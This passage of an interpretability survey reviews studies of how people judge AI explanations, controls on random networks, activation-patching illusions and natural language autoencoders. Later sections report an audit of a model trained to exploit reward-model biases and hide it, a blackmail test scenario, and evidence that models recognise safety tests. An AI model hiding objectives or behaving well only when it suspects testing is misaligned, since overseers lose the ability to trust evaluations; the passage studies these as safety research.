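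People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. This is weak evidence about experts, because participants judged their own knowledge and the researchers tested several such personal factors.

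Readers did resist some of the bad reasoning. Danry and colleagues separated explanations that would prove the verdict if true from those that wouldn't. One explanation supported a headline about plans to expand the US news network Newsmax with the claims that the network had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without any plans to expand. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation had this kind of gap. For true headlines, there was no clear difference.

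Mechanistic accounts can have the same gap. A feature that responds to Texas may be active on the Dallas prompt without contributing to the answer "Austin". A reviewer can notice this gap without access to the model by asking whether the claims, if all true, would establish the conclusion.

The study also appears to contain a mistake. One example trivia question treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are orange. The researchers had each checked the facts independently, so a plausible explanation seems to have misled them. The results for headlines don't depend on this question.

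### From loan applications to driving scenes

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) brought the illusion of explanatory depth into research on AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Their participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the default risk. The explanations came from SHAP, a popular method that splits a prediction into contributions from each input, such as the borrower's education and credit history. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online one with 107, people without technical training felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

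Each explanation covered one loan, and participants had to work out the model's general behaviour from these cases. The Dallas account similarly encourages readers to generalise from one prompt to state capitals in general. But Chromik and colleagues did not use false explanations, so their studies, like the zipper studies, can't show whether people would have accepted them.

In a later study by Yueqing Xuan and colleagues (2025), laypeople who saw explanations of which changes would reverse a model's decision often inferred how much each input mattered, which the explanations did not show. In a follow-up paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), Xuan, Sokol and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each supplies what readers would otherwise guess. For example, someone who learns that cholesterol contributes most to their predicted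 risk of a heart attack may conclude that lowering it is enough. Also showing them which combination of changes would alter the prediction could correct this.

Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal on users, but it would be easy to adopt for mechanistic explanations. For example, the simplified Dallas diagram could come with a note about the connections that bypass Texas.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in short driving scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how far it seemed to refer to a purpose, such as changing lanes to reach an exit. People preferred such explanations to those about how things could have gone differently, whether they thought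 the driver was a human or a machine.

The people who wrote these explanations had only watched the scenes and knew nothing about any car's software. Readers can evidently rate an explanation highly even when it is based on no evidence about the mechanism. Feature names such as "say a capital" also suggest a purpose, so they might make an explanation of a circuit more satisfying, although Gyevnar and colleagues did not study anything like a circuit.

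### Data scientists looking for planted errors

The participants who most resembled specialist reviewers were the data scientists whom Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The researchers watched 11 of them at work and surveyed another 197. Each of the 11 received a dataset, a model that predicted people's incomes, and an interpretability tool, which was either SHAP or a display of a simpler kind of model that people can inspect directly.

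The researchers had deliberately hidden problems in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists noticed this. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, and one noticed that several job categories were duplicates. The group did better on broader questions, and 10 of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today.

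In the wider study, few data scientists could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed suspicious things about it or the researchers had shown them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do this.

This study is some of the best evidence that technical training doesn't prevent people from trusting explanations too much, and also that experience helps. But it observed only 11 people, and all of them had a tool, so the results can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one. Interpretability researchers also usually know their methods better than these participants, who learned about the tools partly from a short printed tutorial.

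Kaur and colleagues called for tests with everyone who uses such tools. In 2022 they proposed basing explanations on theories of how people make sense of information. But six years after the original study, Baer and colleagues describe experiments with users as still comparatively rare.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them find errors. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If a persuasive explanation makes the person accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they catch none of the system's mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations from language models helped people check claims except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. People's average confidence in their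 wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages retrieved from other sources did not solve the problem, since they made people more confident than explanations did, in both wrong and right judgements.

Explanations sometimes make people worse at reasoning about errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess which wrong label a model had given. Visual explanations lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people too much of a model's workings could make them follow its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Such overload is a concern for attribution graphs with hundreds of nodes.

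However, there is also good evidence, reported by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, that explanations can reduce people's overreliance on AI systems. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how hard the explanations are to check. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line and seeing whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap over an unfamiliar curve is much harder to check, because the reader has nothing to compare it with.

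The other experiments fit this idea fairly well. Participants gave low ratings to the systems that saw greyscale pictures, because the participants could compare the answers with the pictures. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, readers could spot a gap between an explanation and its conclusion without knowing whether the headline was true. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the next question. For example, GPT-4 explained that a US programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches.

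Making readers do some of the reasoning themselves may also help. In 2023, Danry and colleagues found that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI system turned its explanation into a question. An author could similarly ask reviewers what should happen to "Austin" if the Texas features were suppressed, before revealing the result. This takes very little effort, and a reviewer who gets the answer wrong learns something about the explanation or about their own understanding of it.

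Expertise also seems to make checking easier. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. However, a bird expert can check the explanation against the bird, while a reviewer usually has no comparable way to see a model's computation.

### No direct experiment with interpretability researchers

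No published experiment seems to have given interpretability researchers matched correct and incorrect accounts of a model's internals and recorded how confident they were in each. Without such an experiment, there is no direct measure of how well they can tell correct accounts from incorrect ones, or how closely their confidence matches their accuracy.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports the nearest substitute, an experiment on individual units of image-recognition networks. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that pushed it strongly in the opposite direction. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. This is a good test of whether people can understand what a unit responds to, but the example images were always genuine, so participants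 never had the chance to accept a false explanation.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend tests in which people use explanations of a model's components to predict its behaviour, identify the causes of its errors and suggest fixes. The prediction and error tests compare people who have an explanation with people who don't. They would show whether explanations are useful, but a reviewer also needs to recognise a wrong explanation, which the recommended tests don't fully cover.

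The existing experiments fill the gap only partly, because their participants answered different questions from a reviewer's:

| What researchers measured | What participants judged or did | What this leaves open for a mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether the explanation was good, or whether they understood the system (heatmaps, loan requests, driving scenes) | A satisfied reader may still doubt that the account is correct |
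| Trust | Whether an answer was right or a system competent (exam questions, greyscale pictures, headlines) | A right answer can come with a wrong account of how the model reached it |
| Prediction | What the system would do next (heatmaps, GPT-4's answers) | People can predict well from a wrong idea of the mechanism |
| Error detection | What was wrong with a model or a claim (income data, wrong labels, fact-checking) | Finding a fault in a model is different from finding one in an explanation of it |

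In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers from fully correct heatmaps, but nine of them described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Some may have struggled to put the pattern into words. Still, a reviewer who predicts an AI's answers correctly may have the wrong mechanism in mind.

Another difficulty is that a correct explanation may describe bad reasoning. The imaginary AI in the heatmap experiment was always right, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the curves. Baer and colleagues suggest varying these two kinds of accuracy separately. A real model might recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and a correct explanation of it would mention the snow. Readers could wrongly reject that explanation because it sounds silly, or prefer a false one about ears and fur. If reviewers make this mistake, they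 will be worst at judging explanations of flawed models, which safety teams most need to understand.

These experiments make it less likely that reviewers can rely on a feeling of understanding. Explanations raised people's confidence more than their ability to judge exam answers or predict GPT-4's behavior. More than a third of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps still felt they understood the AI, and trained data scientists also trusted explanations too much. But it would be wrong to assume that any of these effects is the same size in specialists, since most participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar material.

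Practical difficulties partly explain the lack of a direct study. Barez and colleagues note that experiments with people are usually expensive and that expertise can confound the results. Some explanations are clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in other fields, and vice versa. A result from testing interpretability researchers might therefore not apply to a regulator who reads the same explanation.

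## Convincing results from random networks and known machines

Researchers don't need to recruit expert readers to learn how easily convincing explanations arise. They can run an interpretability method on a system they already understand, or on one that contains nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. If the results look as good as those from a trained model, then good-looking results are weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

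Scientists call such a test a control. A method's results on random networks show how often it produces a high score or a plausible label when training has put no mechanism there. Without a control, reviewers have to guess this rate, as with the 85% assumed for incorrect accounts in the earlier example about fluency. A control can't show that a particular account of a trained model is wrong, but it shows how much a convincing result should count in that account's favour.

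### A dead salmon and a Donkey Kong transistor

The best-known control of this kind comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scans with a common method, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the task.

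A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If pure noise passes the test once in 1,000 tries, about 130 volumes will pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues were arguing for a standard correction for this problem, and when they applied it, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, criticizes how often people cite the salmon study as evidence that brain scanning is unreliable. The study's only figure may be partly responsible, since it shows just the uncorrected result.

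Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand at every level, a simulated classic microprocessor running early video games. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time and checked which of three games would still start. Some transistors were essential for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But these transistors perform simple, general operations, such as part of an addition, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

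No statistical correction would fix this mistake, because removing the transistor really did stop the game and only the description is wrong. Mechanistic accounts face the same risk. Suppressing Haiku's "say a capital" features gave good evidence that they matter on the Dallas prompt, but weaker evidence that the name describes them correctly.

In 2018, the AI researcher Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran an influential control on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifiers' learned weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced plausible maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reviews further problems found in later work. For example, people can alter an image to change the map without changing the classifier's prediction.

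### How language models label and score features

A sparse autoencoder often produces tens of thousands of features, which is too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually give the job to language models:

1. They collect texts on which the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads these texts and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness".
3. A language model that has the description but not the feature's activity predicts where the feature is active in a mixed set of texts.
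4. The researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Scoring the descriptions was expensive because a model had to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to each word. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues later replaced these predictions with cheaper yes-or-no questions.

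A description can score highly by predicting when a feature is active, even if the model doesn't use the feature for anything. Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in 2023. They found that a neuron's activity could correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks involving that concept, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Huang and colleagues later developed RAVEL, a test of whether researchers can edit one fact in a model without disturbing others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

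### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied automatic labelling to language models with random weights. An earlier version of their paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a public family of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from five versions of each:

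- the ordinary trained model
- the same model before any training
- a model with random weights that matched the trained weights in average size and spread
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word or piece of a word
- a noise control, in which the trained model received new random numbers every time a word appeared, so it had no consistent information about the text

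They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For the main score, a language model judged whether the words marked in each text had activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, so 0.5 means chance.

In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Sixteen randomly chosen features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and two from the noise control both scored 0.50. The random versions did worse relative to the trained one in the smallest models.

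The features themselves differed in a way that the average scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as the activity spreads across more words. In the trained model, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random versions, features tended to respond to only one or a few words, even in late layers. Some features of the trained model responded to many words and still had accurate descriptions, whereas descriptions in the random versions generally got worse as the number of words increased.

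One feature of a random network responded to "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reviewer who saw only this label could easily think the network had a concept of ownership, though the three examples make it clear that the feature was responding to a string of letters.

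Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one family of models and used one language model to write and score the descriptions. The experiment shows that automatic scores can be misleading, but it doesn't show that specialists would accept the descriptions, because no people judged them.

### Scores when researchers know the true features

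Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They generated each artificial activation by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They also gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

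Good reconstruction of the activations is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are right. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found 3 out of 3,200 and still reproduced about 67% of the variation.

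Korznikov and colleagues' test was demanding, with 32 times as many features as dimensions. Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with twice as many features as dimensions, and their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly at suitable settings. It is unclear which test is closer to a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues also made their features independent of each other, unlike the features in real models.

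They then used a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and instead limited what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The descriptions of that autoencoder's features scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and it did about as well on RAVEL's editing test.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still qualify. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. Turning one of them 37 degrees towards the other can raise that to about 0.6, so training could align these features much better with a target while they still counted as "close".

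The stricter version, with directions fixed at random, is a better control. It reproduced 58% of the variation and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test, compared with 85% and 0.73 for a normal autoencoder. But it did just as well as the normal one when researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment (0.70 for both). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Chance matches also occurred among the salmon's 130,000 volumes.

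### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

Interventions test what a part of the model does, which is supposed to protect researchers from mistakes like these. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful intervention can also be misleading.

They studied a technique called activation patching. Researchers run a model on one input but replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, that part seems to carry the relevant information. In subspace patching, they replace only the component along a chosen direction *v*, which has length 1:

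patched *h* = *h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, and *p* and *p*′ measure how far the original and the second activation extend along *v*.

Makelov and colleagues describe a tiny network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit does the copying. The first is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs.

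Suppose the original input is 1 and the second input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch works if it changes the output from 1 to 5:

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, *p* is 1/√2 and *p*′ is 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 × *v* = (2, 2, 0) to the activation. The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers half of this difference to the second unit, which can affect the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries *x*, although the network does not normally use it that way.

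Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model correctly predicts Mary as the recipient, partly by using a signal about which name came first. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for a direction carrying this signal in one of the model's processing blocks, although earlier work had found that this block contributed very little. They also searched the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers.

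They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, in log-odds. They then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that could not affect the output:

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole processing block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
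| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole block did not make the model favour the wrong name, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half its preference for the right name. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that should have been irrelevant. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check easily, so Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching in general. They expect misleading directions to be common in processing blocks, where at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the block's output.

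### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of the optimisation method, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the check can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the third unit is obviously the right answer, but removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion too.

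Their calculation leaves the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, makes the patch give 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because this network has only one output and therefore only one direction that can affect it directly. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this example. GPT-2's processing block has 768 outputs, which gives the check more scope to tell them apart.

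Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the real one. They argue that this wouldn't work in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

The two teams largely agree on the measurements for GPT-2 but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues also found that patching the best direction in the block changed about 4% of answers. They consider this a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher figures, such as 85%. They add that a change in log-odds can look large when behaviour stays the same. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in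 their original paper by noting that several components often contribute to one answer. If three components each removed half of the preference, together they would reliably change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case on the point that matters to a reviewer: a patch can change an output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, whatever one calls the effect. This is probably less of a problem for the Haiku experiment on Dallas and Oakland, because the researchers chose California features that were active on an ordinary prompt. A reviewer should be more suspicious when an optimisation method has searched for whichever direction produces the desired output.

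### Explanations as estimates, and tests against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a general lesson from such cases. It lists misleading results on random networks for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and several other methods, and proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation is then a simplified model of the network, which researchers fit to measurements much as they would fit a line to points on a graph. They have to choose which questions *q* the explanation should answer, which explanations *e* to consider, and how to measure the error *D* in each answer. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

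*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, explanation's answer to *q*)

Sometimes several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units called A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. More measurements of the same kind don't break the tie, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation, because these two are equally simple.

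Researchers can tell these explanations apart with a different intervention. If they set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B doesn't predict. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the correct one with both units. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the explanations. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

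The paper's other main proposal is to test results against random networks. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to *B* random versions of it, then calculate a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For most methods this doesn't require training new language models, so it can take fairly little compute.

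The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers clearly outperformed the random versions.

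A third experiment used a small Pythia model's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the last random layer, but rose slightly through the trained layers. The final trained layers clearly did better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in its embeddings. Comparing its results with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much its layers had added.

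### What random networks keep, and the controls already in use

Unlike the dead salmon, which had no information about the photographs, a random network receives real text and passes on much of the text's structure. A word like "terrible" often indicates that a film review is negative, even before any layer has processed it.

Heap and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple calculation. Suppose an input *x* is a combination of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of the features and *D* holds their directions. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix *W* gives

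*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so an autoencoder may be able to find them after the layer too. Real layers are more complicated, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explains. In some of their small experiments, random networks even seemed to make the activations sparser.

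A convincing description of a random network can be true. The "Stark" feature did respond to "Stark", and although its label was wrong, one that just named the word would have been correct. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned the feature in training or used it for something. This also means that a trained model's failure to beat a random one doesn't show that the trained model lacks the information, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out about its own results on parts of speech.

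The right control depends on the claim. To test whether a model's later layers compute a property, researchers should compare them with random layers that receive the same trained embeddings. To test whether one block matters, they can randomise only that block. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows whether it could fit arbitrary labels.

Interpretability researchers were using controls well before these criticisms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports what happens when descriptions of features are scored on randomly chosen texts alone, rather than partly on the texts that activate a feature most. The scores were much lower, but the learned features still did better than the simpler alternatives. In the same year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automatic scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from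 a random one. Adam Karvonen and colleagues later found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Useful chess concepts may not show up as single tokens the way many language concepts do, so a random network would get less information about them from its input.

A comparison in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, helps to reconcile these results. Autoencoders trained on a real language model were only slightly better than those trained on a random one when a language model scored the automatic descriptions of their features. They were much better on most tests that used known concepts, such as finding features that detect a particular topic. The random model scored higher on one test, probably because its probes were so inaccurate from the start that the scores weren't comparable. A reviewer should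 therefore give little weight to a high average score for automatic descriptions, and more to a clear advantage over a random network on concepts chosen in advance.

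## Explanations of activations written in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a feature label such as "Texas" describes a single direction. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, after using it in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. NLAs are the clearest case of a method that produces fluent text about a model's internals but isn't directly rewarded in training for making that text true.

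### From an activation to English and back

An NLA consists of two models, which both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations researchers want to describe. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair in four steps:

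1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet stops.
2. In a warm start, the verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor turns them back into activations.
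4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor also learns from each attempt, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

Both models train to reduce the same loss:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

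FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also penalise the verbalizer for drifting away from the style it learned from Claude's summaries. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

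KL = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)]

where *p*(*w*) is the verbalizer's current probability of writing *w* as the next token and *p*₀(*w*) is the probability it gave *w* after the warm start.

An NLA's text reads well, whether or not it is true, because the verbalizer imitates Claude and is penalized when it stops. The quality of the writing declined during training, while the descriptions became more informative on five tests in which the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain. Some of the gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one test.

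### Rabbits, Russian and a planted objective

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases in which researchers checked their descriptions against something else. In one case, the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

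To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results and added it to the model's activation:

new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the completions no longer mentioned a rabbit, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

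The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit only reversed the incentive. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

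NLAs have also led researchers to a real fault in a model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

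This is strong evidence because the training examples exist independently of the NLA's text. It supports the method as a source of good leads, but a few successes don't show how many leads fail.

An audit of a model with a planted objective gives an actual success rate. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents said reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours.

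According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but without access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models.

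The NLA clearly helped, but most audits still failed. It also gave no advantage when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, where a query for "reward model" soon turned up the invented study. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the main clue.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

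Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and, in one transcript, gave no sign of suspicion. The NLA's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

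Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against the model's real state, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** Descriptions showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and in 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.
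- **Steering.** The researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from those it has when a prompt states that it is undergoing testing. The measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences could be noise.

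These results are good evidence that the text responds to something in the model connected with testing. The percentages mean less, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If mentions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would flag 26% of transcripts. The measure can also miss obvious cases, since on the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

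Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They point out that this state might represent something simpler than a belief about being tested, such as artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, in which case it would respond the same way to all three manipulations. This seems right for the rewritten prompts in particular, because making a prompt more realistic also removes its exam-style formatting.

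### How often the text is wrong

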